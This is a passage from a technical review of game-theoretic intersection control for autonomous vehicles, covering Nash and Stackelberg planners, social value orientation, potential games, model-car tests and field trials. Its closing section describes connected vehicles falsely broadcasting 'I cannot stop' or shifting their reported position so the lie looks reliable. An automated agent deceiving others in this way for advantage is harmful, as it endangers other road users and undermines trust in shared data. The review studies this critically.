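Hang and colleagues also avoid games that aren't needed. Each car has a risk field along its predicted path, which fades with distance and is stronger for aggressive cars. If the combined risk at the predicted collision point is below a threshold, the two cars skip the game and plan independently. Otherwise they play it as a pair, much like the cars of Li and colleagues. On a real-time test computer, this event trigger roughly halved the average computing time per step:

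| Solution | Every pair plays | Only risky pairs play |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 22.6 ms | 11.6 ms |
| Stackelberg | 24.1 ms | 12.9 ms |

At these speeds, a car could replan more than 75 times a second.

The method for the Nash solution comes with a mathematical guarantee of a single equilibrium only if the cars affect each other weakly. The guarantee doesn't cover two cars on a collision course, where the game matters, because they affect each other strongly. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such games can have several equilibria with different crossing orders, and that the solver's starting guess affects which one it finds. The choice between "A first" and "B first" in the chicken table is therefore still unresolved, and two cars with different starting guesses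 could settle it differently.

### Three cars turning left

In the first test of Hang and colleagues, car 1 came from the south, car 2 from the east and car 3 from the west, and all three turned left. Car 1's path crossed both of the others. These are the aggressiveness values and the shortest times to collision in the Stackelberg version:

| Scenario | κ of cars 1, 2, 3 | Cars 1 and 2 | Cars 1 and 3 |
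|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.82 s | 3.87 s |
| B | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 46.58 s | 10.60 s |
| C | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.43 s | 6.85 s |
| D | 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.80 s | 7.15 s |

In scenario A, cars 2 and 3 slowed down for car 1 and accelerated afterwards. In B, they braked much more sharply. In C, car 1 went noticeably faster while the other two drove much as before. In D, cars 1 and 2 both kept going and came very close to each other.

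Hang and colleagues conclude that the time to collision shrinks as aggressiveness rises, but their results don't quite support this, because car 1 is more aggressive in C than in A and yet both margins are longer. The short margins are all between cars with similar styles. The margin between cars 1 and 2 is 3.82 seconds when both have an aggressiveness of 0.5 and only 0.80 seconds when the values are 0.8 and 0.9, while every pair that differs by 0.3 has more than 5 seconds. A difference in style acts partly as a priority rule, since the car that puts less weight on delay gives way.

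The result can contradict the right-hand rule. In scenario A, car 2 was on car 1's right and, at their starting speeds, was about 4 seconds from the centre, compared with 4.6 for car 1. Car 2 should have gone first under the rule, but it yielded.

The Nash and Stackelberg versions produced similar driving. The followers' speeds hardly differed, but the leader adjusted its speed more in the Stackelberg version, most visibly when its style resembled its rival's. Margins were slightly shorter in the Nash version, for example 3.71 seconds instead of 3.82 between cars 1 and 2 in scenario A.

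### Five cars with mixed conflicts

The second test added merging and following. Car 1 drove from west to east and car 2 from north to south, cars 3 and 4 turned left from the north, and car 5 turned right from the south. When car 3 had a κ of 0.85 and car 1 had 0.5, car 3 moved into the middle lane rather than follow the slow car 4, and car 1 slowed down to let it in. When car 3 had a κ of 0.2 and car 1 had 0.9, car 3 braked and stayed behind car 4, and car 1 crossed at high speed.

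The choice between the Nash and Stackelberg solutions mattered more here. In the run with the aggressive car 3, the shortest time to collision between cars 1 and 2 was 2.53 seconds under Nash and 3.93 under Stackelberg. In the other run, it was 5.74 seconds under Nash and 6.28 under Stackelberg. Stackelberg also did better in the earlier lane-change game, where its cost for the normal style was over 20% lower than under Nash.

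A leader that predicts the follower's response correctly can always do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, because it could choose its Nash path. The safety advantage is less predictable, and six scenarios are too few to establish it. Hang and colleagues compared their two solutions only with each other, not with a simple rule such as "first come, first served".

### When a crash is only a large cost

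The 0.80 seconds in scenario D are evidence of a weakness in the payoffs. The crossing term cannot exceed 1/ε, however bad the crash, and a car with κ = 0.9 gives it a weight of only 0.1. In the worked example, when car B has κ = 0.8, it holds its speed and arrives 0.4 seconds after A. With that gap, two ordinary cars crossing at right angles at 10 metres per second would collide.

Khakpour and colleagues found the same problem in a richer differential game, which they fitted to 819 vehicles recorded at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They built 93 conflicts much tighter than any in the recordings, with two vehicles due at the conflict point within 2 seconds of each other. With the weight on avoiding conflicts at 100, 43% of these ended in a collision, because near contact braking worsened a vehicle's score more than the conflict penalty did. Raising the weight to 1,000 reduced this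 to 12%. Collisions disappeared only when they also replaced the soft barrier around each car with a much stiffer one that followed its rectangular outline.

The right weight could not be estimated from the recordings because real drivers rarely came close enough for the term to matter. Khakpour and colleagues therefore recommend setting it from a safety target. An engineer who only copied the styles of careful drivers would learn little about what those drivers do in an emergency.

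### Caring about the other driver

The weight κ trades a car's own safety against its own delay. A considerate driver also counts what the other driver gains or loses. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, model this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the preference as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward.

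At 0° a driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver counts both rewards equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° only the other driver's reward. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who prefers that the other lose. In psychological studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic.

Take the chicken table, in which a car that waits for the other loses 5 and each loses 6 if both stop. Car B is waiting and will go if A lets it. If A goes first, A gets 0 and B gets −5, so A's utility is −5 sin φ. If A yields, the payoffs swap and A's utility is −5 cos φ. A prefers to yield when

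−5 cos φ > −5 sin φ, that is, when φ > 45°.

This holds only if B goes when A stops. If B also stops, A's payoff from stopping is −6 cos φ − 6 sin φ, which is worse than the −5 sin φ from going at every angle from 0° to 90°. Even a pure altruist should then go, because waiting would delay B by another second for no benefit.

As in the game of Sadigh and colleagues, the leader does not have to go first. In a simulation in *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2022), a courteous car was the leader but chose to yield to an egoistic one, because the courtesy term made yielding worth more.

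The conflict returns when both cars are equally altruistic. If both drivers have an angle of 60°, each goes with a probability of 2.8% in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 5.9% for egoists, so they wait even longer.

*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) shows that in two-player games with continuous choices and quadratic costs, some combinations of angles push the equilibrium towards infinity. The toy example with the two speeds has this flaw. If both drivers are at 45°, any two speeds that add up to 10 form an equilibrium. If the angles have tangents of 0.5 and 1.6 (about 27° and 58°), the equations give speeds of 100 and −120. Speed limits would stop a real car from reaching such speeds, but the designer could no longer easily predict its behaviour from its angle.

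### Reading a driver's angle from the road

The car has to infer each driver's angle. Schwarting and colleagues predict the path a driver would take at each candidate angle and give the most weight to the angles whose paths come closest to the real one. They tested this on 92 recorded motorway merges and measured the squared position error. Compared with a model in which the cars ignore each other's reactions, a game among egoists lowered the error by 5%, the best fixed angle for each encounter by 18%, and an angle re-estimated during the encounter by 25%. Merging drivers were also more competitive than those already in the lane.

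Their only intersection example is a simulated left turn against oncoming traffic. Two egoistic cars drove on, an altruistic third car slowed down, and the autonomous car turned through the gap.

In *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023) used recordings of crossings without signals. They define a driver's reward as speed divided by distance to the conflict point, which is the inverse of the time to the conflict point (TCP). The social value orientation angle is then the arctangent of the driver's own TCP divided by the other's. They trained simulated cars to reproduce the recorded angles, and the resulting paths were closer to human driving than those of a program that copied recorded actions. But this definition can make a driver seem altruistic just for being further from the conflict point in time. A driver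 4 seconds away who meets one 2 seconds away gets an angle of 63°, close to altruism, even without slowing down.

### What follows when a car misjudges a style

Hang and colleagues set the aggressiveness values by hand, and the solver knew all of them. On the road, a car would have to estimate them. In the worked example, suppose A believes B's κ is 0.5 when it is actually 0.8. A expects B to slow down and arrive a second later, so it keeps its speed. B arrives only 0.4 seconds later, and they crash. If A had known κ, it could have sped up or braked.

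Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, measured how often this happens in a simulated crossing of two cars. They drew 300 random pairs of aggressiveness values and ran the same pairs under different assumptions:

| What each car knows or assumes | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| It knows the other's style | 0 |
| It infers the other's style and assumes the other knows its own | 12 |
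| It infers the other's style and models how the other is learning | 4 |
| As above, and it also moves so as to reveal its own style | 0 |

The 12 collisions come from one car misjudging the other's driving style. Suppose A is aggressive and B doesn't know it yet, so B drives on. A assumes that B does know and that a cautious driver would therefore have braked, so it wrongly concludes that B is aggressive too.

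The remedy assumes that each car knows how the other updates its estimates and that both start from the same initial guesses. Cars from one manufacturer could meet these conditions, but a human driver would not. There were no collisions when the designers gave enough weight to revealing one's driving style, but one occurred at the smallest weight they tried. Even zero collisions in 300 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1%.

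In the 2022 simulation, the courteous leader stopped early, so the other car had little to react to, and the leader's estimate of the other car's style improved more slowly than in the other runs. Human driving styles vary widely. Given the destination and arrival time, the game of Khakpour and colleagues reproduced vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 metre when its weights were fitted to each driver, but 2.47 metres for new drivers when it used the average weights of their group.

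### More players and imperfect execution

Solving a single game for all vehicles slows down sharply as vehicles are added. Khakpour and colleagues' unoptimised solver took 1.9 seconds for two vehicles, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four. That is fast enough to simulate traffic but too slow for a car that must replan several times a second. Hang and colleagues keep their method fast by splitting traffic into pairs. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a differential game for many vehicles that can also distinguish major from minor roads. In its simulation, cars on the major road kept close to their target speeds, while cars on the minor road either cleared the crossing quickly or waited.

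Hang and colleagues compute open-loop paths, meaning that each car plans its controls as a function of time, assuming the others will carry out their plans exactly. Replanning at every step corrects for deviations, but only after they have happened. Khakpour and colleagues instead compute a feedback strategy, a rule for how each car adjusts if any of them strays from the planned path.

The bicycle model also assumes that a car accelerates exactly as commanded and that its tyres don't slip. A car that brakes a quarter of a second late at 10 metres per second ends up 2.5 metres ahead of its planned position. Hang and colleagues tested their program on real computing hardware but with simulated cars, so their results show how fast the program runs but not how closely a real car can follow its path.

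## Nash and Stackelberg controllers compared in simulation and on model cars

Unlike simulated cars, physical cars don't accelerate exactly as their controllers order, and their controllers don't have the other car's exact position. Kataria and colleagues ran the same Nash and Stackelberg controllers in simulation and on model cars to find out how much these differences matter at an intersection. They also gave two cars the same role, leader or follower, to see what happens when the roles don't determine who goes first.

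### The model cars and their costs

The cars are Quanser QCar 2 models, one tenth of full size. Each has a depth camera, a laser scanner, a motion sensor, wheel sensors and an onboard computer. The researchers first simulated each scenario 100 times, then connected the controllers to a virtual QCar to catch errors such as reversed plus and minus signs, and finally drove the physical cars. Several tests used a speed of 0.4 metres per second, which corresponds to about 4 metres per second (14 km/h) for a full-size car.

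Each car drives straight through the crossing and controls only its acceleration. The controller has a short list of possible accelerations for each car. It predicts where every combination would take the two cars over the next 15 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 seconds in total, assuming that each car holds its acceleration throughout. On the model cars it repeats this calculation 100 times a second. A car's cost is

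J = θ₁ Σ ((v − v₀)/v₀)² + θ₂ Σ a² + θ₃ Σ [tanh(β(s − d)) + 1],

where each sum runs over the 15 steps. The first term grows as the speed v departs from the desired speed v₀, and the second penalises strong acceleration or braking a. The third depends on the distance d between the centres of the two cars and on a safety distance s. The three θs are weights, and β sets how abruptly the third term rises.

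The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so each step adds between 0 and 2 to the collision term. If s is 0.5 metres and β is 10, for example, a step adds 0.04 at a distance of 0.7 metres, 1 at 0.5 metres, 1.96 at 0.3 metres and almost 2 when the two centres coincide. The penalty hardly grows once the cars are well inside the safety distance, so the controller penalizes a near miss almost as much as a crash. The differential game of Hang and colleagues had a similar cap.

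### One function for both cars

The Nash controller relies on this being a potential game, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a car's own cost whenever that car alone changes its action. When the two cars' actions minimize the potential, neither car can reduce its cost by switching alone, because that would lower the potential further. Those actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

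The chicken table from the beginning is a potential game. With the signs reversed, so that payoffs become costs, each car's cost splits into two parts. A car pays 5 for stopping and nothing for going, whatever the other does. In addition, each pays 100 if both go, 1 if both stop and nothing otherwise. The potential is the sum of the two cars' own parts plus the shared part, counted once:

| | B goes | B stops |
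|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 100 | 5 |
| **A stops** | 5 | 11 |

If both cars have stopped and A decides to go, A's cost and the potential both fall by 6, from 6 to 0 and from 11 to 5. The potential has its lowest value, 5, at both of the good equilibria. The costs on the model cars split in the same way, because speed and effort depend only on a car's own acceleration, and the distance between the cars is the same for both.

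A small advantage for one car breaks the tie. For example, if A is already moving, its penalty for stopping might be 6 instead of 5. The potential is then 5 if A goes first and 6 if B goes first, so a search for the lowest potential always selects "A first".

*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2022), on which the Nash controller builds, compares this search with a method in which the cars take turns improving their own actions. That method also reaches an equilibrium, but it can be the worse one. If both cars are standing and B chooses first, B goes, A has no reason to follow, and the process ends at 6.

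### What the cars did

Most of the tests had the same outcome in simulation and on the physical cars:

| Test | Simulation | Model cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal start | both stop for good | both stop for good |
| Nash, unequal start | one car goes first | one car goes first |
| Leader and follower, equal start | leader goes, follower yields | leader goes, follower yields |
| Leader and follower, follower has an advantage | role and collision cost decide | role and position decide |
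| Two leaders | one reportedly yields | collision |
| Two followers | no run | both wait |
| Other car keeps a constant speed, Nash | yields | yields |
| Other car keeps a constant speed, leader | yields | yields |
| Other car slows unexpectedly, Nash | changes its decision | stays stopped |
| Other car slows unexpectedly, follower | yields | stays stopped |
| Other car slows unexpectedly, leader | no run | goes once the way is free |

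Under the Nash controller, small differences in starting speed or position were enough to decide which car crossed first. In the simulation, one car started at 0.4 metres per second and the other from rest. In the test with model cars, one started 1.2 metres from the crossing and the other 1 metre.

With consistent leader and follower roles, even cars that started equally got through the intersection. The leader still gave way when the other car drove on at 0.4 metres per second without reacting, because it kept recalculating from the other car's actual motion and eventually calculated that braking was better than going. It left less room than the Nash car did. In the simulated version of this test, the Nash car stayed at least 2.29 metres from the other car and averaged 0.13 metres per second, while the leader came within 1.26 metres and averaged 0.20.

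Caution was a disadvantage in the runs where the other car braked. The physical Nash car and the physical follower had stopped to let the other car through, and they stayed stopped when it slowed down. Only the leader took the opportunity to cross. If the other car had also stopped, either one would have been in a deadlock with it.

The longest calculation took 0.7619 milliseconds, less than 8% of the 10 milliseconds between decisions, so computing time was not a problem. On average, the Nash controller needed about 0.04 milliseconds and the Stackelberg controller about 0.28. Both published algorithms search the same table of action pairs, so this sevenfold difference probably comes from how the researchers programmed them. These times are for a game between only two cars and exclude the work of locating the other car.

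### Did the simulated leaders pass safely?

Kataria and colleagues report that when both cars acted as leaders, one gave way in simulation and the other passed safely, but on the model cars neither gave way and the cars collided. The researchers attribute the difference to the physical cars' noisy estimates of position and speed, which can change the action the controller selects.

The simulation data for two leaders are hard to reconcile with a safe pass. The smallest distance between the centres of the cars averaged 0.023 metres over 100 trials, compared with 1.262 metres for one leader and one follower. A tenth-scale car is roughly 0.2 metres wide, so two cars must overlap if their centres are closer than that. Since a distance can't be negative, an average of 0.023 metres means that the centres could have stayed 0.2 metres apart in at most 11 trials, and the cars must have overlapped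 in at least 89.

The most likely explanation is that the simulated cars drove through each other. A simple motion model tracks each car as a moving point, and nothing happens when two points meet unless the program checks for contact. One car could then have stopped and appeared to yield. This is an inference, and the figure could also be a misprint.

It is also unclear why only one of the leaders would yield. The simulation had no sensor noise, and both cars started from rest with the same role. If their distances and programs were identical as well, they should have made the same choice at every step.

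If the 0.023-metre figure is correct, the simulation predicted the crash and sensor noise is not needed to explain it. The test is then weak evidence that physical cars behave differently from simulated ones. Kataria and colleagues still draw sound advice from the collision, which is to add safety margins and a safety mechanism that works even when the estimates are wrong. The braking test shows a clearer discrepancy, because the simulated Nash car changed its decision and the physical one stayed put. However, the researchers list one observed behaviour for each hardware test, not how often it occurred.

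### Why two Nash cars both yield

Two identical Nash cars could have chosen either of the two good equilibria, but both stopped. Kataria and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the costs. Symmetry explains why the potential has two equally low points, but not why both cars would pick a third outcome that is worse for each of them.

The published algorithm suggests a possible cause. For each of its own car's accelerations, the controller goes through the other car's accelerations. It replaces the best combination found so far only if a new one is strictly better, so in a tie it keeps the first. If two equilibria tie and the list of accelerations starts with the hardest braking, each car chooses the equilibrium in which it brakes and the other goes, so both stop.

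If the list started with the strongest acceleration, each car would find the equilibrium in which it goes, and they would collide. The order of a list in the program would then determine whether the cars deadlock or crash. This too is an inference, because Kataria and colleagues don't state the order. Reversing the list would test it.

There are two reasons to doubt this. Estimates on physical cars are seldom exactly equal, and any difference would break the tie, although two cars still at their starting marks might have had identical readings. The safety distance may also be so large that a car is penalised just for driving past a waiting one. Stopping could then be the best outcome for both.

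If the tie is the cause, it is easy to fix for cars that share a rule for naming each other. Both controllers could go through the left car's accelerations one by one, starting with the hardest braking, and through the right car's accelerations for each of these. Both would then first find the equilibrium in which the left car brakes and the right car goes. This uses priority to the right as a tie-break between equilibria.

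### Measuring disputed leadership

Both wrong pairings on the model cars are conflicts as Geary and colleagues define them, because the cars disagree about who leads and so aim for different equilibria. Cars can disagree about who leads without being in conflict. For example, if B is already in the middle of the crossing and can't stop in time, A will let it pass whichever car A considers the leader.

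A similar problem arises in racing. In an example from *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017), the cars collide if each assumes that the equilibrium best for itself will be chosen. The paper therefore selects the equilibrium with the highest payoff for the leader, so the cars must again agree on which of them leads. *Who Plays First?* (2024) instead optimises the order of play, and notes that most earlier methods were limited to two players in a fixed order.

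Geary and colleagues prefer to change the payoffs, as in the earlier example of the altruistic car B, and they measure how well this works in a lane-change game. The car that gets its way earns 1 and the other 0. A car prefers to let the other go first if α, the weight it gives to the other's reward, is above ½. Two cars are in conflict if both weights are above ½, because both yield, or if both are below, because both push ahead. If the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, each case happens in a quarter of encounters, so the cars are in conflict 50% of the time, compared with 100% without altruism.

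Their improved version, which they call augmented altruism, takes into account that the other car is altruistic too. Each car counts the other's adjusted reward instead of its raw one:

r₁\* = (1 − α₁) r₁ + α₁ r₂\*, and r₂\* = (1 − α₂) r₂ + α₂ r₁\*.

Solving the two equations gives

r₁\* = ((1 − α₁) r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂) r₂) / (1 − α₁α₂).

With these rewards, the share of encounters in conflict falls to about 39%. An earlier simulation had a similar result. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, tried 25 combinations of weights and found conflicts in 13 with ordinary altruism and in 9 with augmented altruism.

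The formula also has a drawback. Take two cars with α = 0.6. Under ordinary altruism, each values going first at 0.4 and letting the other go first at 0.6, so both yield. Under augmented altruism, going first is worth 0.4/0.64 = 0.625 and yielding 0.24/0.64 = 0.375, so both push ahead. In general, augmented altruism eliminates conflicts in which both cars yield, but raises those in which both push ahead from 25% of encounters to 39%. The total falls, but the remaining conflicts are the more dangerous kind, so augmented altruism would be a poor choice for a car at a crossing unless the car had a separate safeguard against collisions.

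The method also assumes that each car knows the other's rewards and altruism, and it beats ordinary altruism only if the two cars' stakes are fairly similar. In the cases that Geary and colleagues plotted, its advantage disappeared when one car had about three times as much to gain from going first as the other.

The researchers also tested whether people think this way. Eleven participants drove a simulated car with the arrow keys and produced more than 1,400 lane-change trajectories with an automated car. When asked to drive considerately, participants let the automated car go first. When they were told to hurry and the automated car was also selfish, the cars crashed.

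In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the automated car would be more or less aggressive than they were, although it always drove passively. Those who expected an aggressive car merged behind it, and those who expected a passive one merged ahead. Geary and colleagues take this as support for augmented altruism, since ordinary altruism depends only on a driver's own altruism weight. But an entirely selfish driver would do the same, because merging behind is the best response to a car that won't yield, so the experiment shows that expectations affect merging but not that altruism is the reason.

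### More than two cars

A real crossing often has more than two cars. *Nash or Stackelberg?* (Bateman, Xin, Tseng and Liu, 2024) compares pairwise and multi-player versions of Nash and Stackelberg games at simulated intersections. Pairwise games work as in the leader-follower model of Li and colleagues, while a multi-player game includes all cars at once. According to the summary by Kataria and colleagues, the comparison covered safety, travel efficiency and computing time. Multi-player Nash games tended to be more robust than pairwise games when a vehicle broke the traffic rules, but they took longer to compute as the number of players rose.

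A thesis with the same design, *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games*, adds a hybrid of the Stackelberg game and the potential game.

With five possible accelerations for each car, a game among five cars has 125 times as many combinations as a game between two. If computing time grew in proportion, the longest Nash calculation in the constant-speed test on the model cars would go from 0.21 milliseconds to about 26, too long for a controller that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds.

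Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, seek a compromise between pairwise and multi-player games. In their game, every player can only go or yield. Road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path form the first level, those whose paths cross the paths of first-level users form the second, and so on. The ego vehicle plays against as many complete levels as its computer can handle. It also treats road users on parallel paths as a single player, represented by the one most likely to hit it.

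In one example, this reduces a game with 26 players to one with 4, and the number of combinations from 2²⁶, about 67 million, to 16. The program can also split the game if two groups of neighbours do not interact with each other. A six-player game becomes two three-player games and one two-player game, which takes 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 combinations instead of 64. In simulations with 9 or 10 vehicles, the ego vehicle decided in under 10 milliseconds.

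The larger game also avoids some unnecessary waiting. Suppose car 2 has priority over the ego vehicle but must wait for a pedestrian who is not in the ego vehicle's way. In a pairwise game, the ego vehicle yields to car 2, and both stand still. In the three-player game, the ego vehicle predicts that car 2 will wait, so it goes. This is faster, but it relies on car 2 having detected the pedestrian, whereas yielding would be safe even if car 2 had not.

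Liu and colleagues prove that leaving distant road users out of the game does not make the ego vehicle's decision unsafe, because the vehicle always plays against everyone whose path crosses its own. The proof assumes that the designer has chosen payoffs that make the Nash decision safe for the players in the game.

Potential games suit larger groups because a program can minimise one function numerically instead of listing every combination. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic*, use this for intersections where CAVs meet human drivers. They build the potential as in the chicken example, by adding up each vehicle's own part and counting the part shared by each pair once. They give more weight to vehicles that affect the group more, and adjust their estimate of a human driver's preferences when the driver does not behave as predicted.

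About eight vehicles met in each simulation run, and the researchers based the human drivers on recordings from a Shanghai intersection. A run succeeded if no vehicles crashed and all of them cleared the intersection within 40 seconds. When 37.5% of the vehicles were CAVs, 93% of the runs succeeded with both adjustments and 79% without them. When all were CAVs, the rates were 99% and 96%. Collisions occurred in 1% of runs when up to half the vehicles were CAVs, and in none at higher shares. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so zero collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

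Fang and colleagues argue that a potential game prevents deadlock because its global optimum is unique. The optimum isn't always unique, though, since two outcomes in the chicken table tie for the lowest value. A tie should do little harm in their system because the connected vehicles receive their actions from one joint solution, but two Nash cars that each solve the game alone don't have this protection.

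### Tests on full-size vehicles

At least one game of this kind has been used to drive a bus. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a differential game with a Nash solution that takes right of way into account. The program gives every road user a number between −1 and 1. Pedestrians on the crossing get 1, and a car facing a red light gets −1. Cars whose priority is only relative, such as those at a yield sign, get values between −0.25 and 0.25. These values change how heavily the game penalizes a car for changing its speed or steering. The penalty is 3.5 times the normal level for a car at −0.25 and about a third below normal for a car at 0.25, which therefore drives more assertively.

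Adding traffic rules to the game can break the tie between two good equilibria without assigning a leader. In simulation, two cars started from the same positions at the same speeds in each run, and only the position of the yield sign changed. The ego vehicle yielded when the sign was on its own road and went first when it was on the other road. In an earlier version of the game without traffic rules, the ego vehicle yielded even though it had priority.

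The program makes ten decisions a second and took under 30 milliseconds for each, less than 30% of the time available. Shu and colleagues then installed it on a full-size university shuttle bus, which approached a two-way stop, halted at the sign and crossed. The test shows that a vehicle can solve the game with its own sensors on a real road. It is weaker evidence about disputed right of way, because the stop sign already required the bus to wait.

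Driverless cars from different companies now share streets and sometimes block each other. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports a standoff that began when one of the Waymos turned right into the wrong lane, a driving error rather than a contested crossing.

Fang and colleagues recorded a contested crossing at a test site in China. Two full-size automated cars, running an autonomous-driving start-up's software, met a car with an experienced human driver. All three accelerated for the first 8 seconds. At around 10 seconds they were so close that all three braked abruptly and stopped. The human driver soon left the intersection. The two automated cars stayed where they were until their safety drivers took over, one after about 24 seconds and the other after about 35.

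The researchers then ran their own potential game on the automated cars and added three simulated human-driven vehicles, which the real cars treated as if they were on the road. One simulated driver did not give way when the program expected it to. The program raised its estimate of that driver's aggressiveness and slowed one of the automated cars to let it pass. The real human driver, who received optional speed suggestions by radio, began to accelerate but followed the suggestion after noticing several fast vehicles. All the vehicles got through without a deadlock.

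The two runs differed in more than their software. The second also had more vehicles and a human driver who received suggestions, and such suggestions might have helped the start-up's software too. Fang and colleagues describe only one run of each kind. A fairer comparison would repeat the first encounter many times, with the same three cars and no advice to the driver, and change only the software.

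## Vehicles that misreport or ignore priority

In *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated intersections where some cars wrongly claim priority or drive at random. Four cars approach, one on each road, and signal which way they will go. Each follows a fixed path and chooses its acceleration ten times a second.

Each car keeps its own ranking of the cars at the crossing and computes the Nash equilibrium of a game in which they choose in that order. In effect, this is a leader-follower game with up to four cars, each anticipating the best responses of those ranked below it. Cars with different rankings therefore solve different games.

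The ranking also affects the penalties. Each car is penalised for driving below the speed limit of 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h) and for being less than 25 metres from a car whose path conflicts with its own. The first-ranked car is exempt from the closeness penalty, but every car receives a huge penalty if the gap shrinks to half a metre. For a lower-ranked car driving at 5 metres per second, 10 metres from a conflicting car, the speed penalty is (16.7 − 5)² ≈ 137 and the closeness penalty is 20 × (25 − 10)² = 4,500. Lower-ranked cars therefore slow down to keep their distance, while the first-ranked car drives on.

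The simulated drivers come in four types:

| Type | Starting ranking | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful ("angelic") | follows the right-of-way rules | a change in the right of way, or wrong predictions |
| Selfish but flexible ("intermediate") | puts itself first | wrong predictions |
| Selfish ("demonic") | puts itself first | nothing |
| Random ("irrational") | none | it picks accelerations at random |

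### How a lawful car forms and revises its ranking

A lawful car ranks vehicles inside the crossing above those still outside. It then applies the Japanese rule of priority to the left, and after that ranks a car more than 2 metres closer to the centre above one farther away. It orders any cars still tied at random. With four cars, the model drops the left-hand rule because the rule forms a cycle, which can't be expressed as a ranking. If all four are outside and about equally far from the centre, each lawful car independently draws one of the 24 possible rankings. The chance that two or more put themselves first is 26%, and the chance that none does is 32%.

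The car then compares what the others do with what it predicted. Suppose A has priority and expects B to brake, but B accelerates. If the right of way hasn't changed, A computes the equilibrium for every possible ranking and looks for the ranking whose equilibrium best matches the observed accelerations. Here that would be a ranking with B first. If several match equally well, A picks the one that makes it accelerate least.

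A adopts the new ranking immediately if it makes A more cautious. If it would make A bolder, A adopts it with a probability of 25% at each step, which delays the change by 0.4 seconds on average. The adaptive level-k car that mistook a law-abiding driver for a timid one had no such delay before becoming bolder.

Cars break deadlocks by random probing, with the same 25% probability as in the leader-follower model. In this model, however, only a car that ranks itself first or that noticed the deadlock a step earlier may probe.

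### One selfish car and one random car

Pruekprasert and colleagues ran each mix of drivers 1,000 times from a standing start and 1,000 times with random starting speeds. In this table, the standing start comes first:

| Drivers | Collisions | Cars on conflicting paths inside together | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lawful | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.5% | 5.7 s, 5.5 s |
| Three lawful, one selfish | 0%, 0% | 0.2%, 1.4% | 5.4 s, 5.1 s |
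| Four selfish but flexible | 0%, 0% | 0%, 9.4% | 5.9 s, 5.6 s |
| Three selfish but flexible, one random | 0.4%, 1.1% | 4.0%, 14.3% | 9.2 s, 7.6 s |

(The paper prints 9.988 seconds for the 9.2, but the 91.88 steps of 0.1 seconds beside it make 9.2.)

A single selfish car among four made traffic slightly faster. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that it forces its way through, which leaves the other three with an easier decision. It has the same effect as an agreed leader, because the others soon learn that it won't yield.

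The tests did not include two selfish cars that never change their rankings. Each would expect the other to give way, like the model cars that collided after both claimed the leader's role by mistake. Only the penalty that applies at half a metre could stop the selfish cars.

That penalty works in the simulation because the cars can brake much harder than real cars can. Their only braking option is 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity, which stops a car from 60 km/h in 2.8 metres. A real car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs about 17 metres. The simulated cars also know each other's positions and speeds exactly. The zeros in the table therefore show that the revision rule can correct wrong beliefs about priority, but not that a real car would have time to act on the correction.

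### Announcing "I cannot stop"

A connected car can also try to change the other car's belief directly. Suppose A has priority in the chicken table, so B expects to wait and lose 5. B falsely broadcasts "I cannot stop". If A believes this, it expects to lose 100 by going and 5 by stopping, so it stops and B gets 0. If A ignores the message and goes, B brakes and loses 5, as it would have without the message. Lying may therefore help B at no risk, as long as B watches A and can still brake.

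The message works only if enough of the cars that send it are telling the truth. If A goes despite the message, it loses 100 if the message is true and nothing if it is false, because a lying B brakes. Stopping loses A 5, so A should stop if more than 5% of such messages are true. Suppose that 10 cars in 1,000 have failed brakes and all 10 send the message. A should stop until 190 of the other 990 cars also send it. If all 1,000 send it, only 1% of the messages are true, and A loses 1 on average by going and 5 by stopping. A then goes, the liars gain nothing, and the cars with failed brakes crash.

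In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the leader-follower model, studied such lies between two CAVs in *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games*. The cars are 5 metres long, travel at 40 km/h and cross roads 10 metres wide. Each decides once, at the same distance from the crossing, whether to pass or yield. They conflict if one is less than 15 metres behind the other.

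If the gap is 5 metres, yielding would delay the car behind by 0.9 seconds and the car in front by 1.8 seconds, so the total delay is lower if the front car goes first. But the car behind can falsely claim that it has already decided to pass. If the front car believes the claim and yields, the car behind saves 0.9 seconds and the front car loses 1.8.

The car behind can also misreport its position, which is harder to detect. Each car measures positions with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres, and connected cars average their measurements to reduce this error. If the car behind shifts its reported position by 0.2 metres, the average moves by 0.1 metres but its scatter stays as small as with honest sharing, so the estimate looks reliable.

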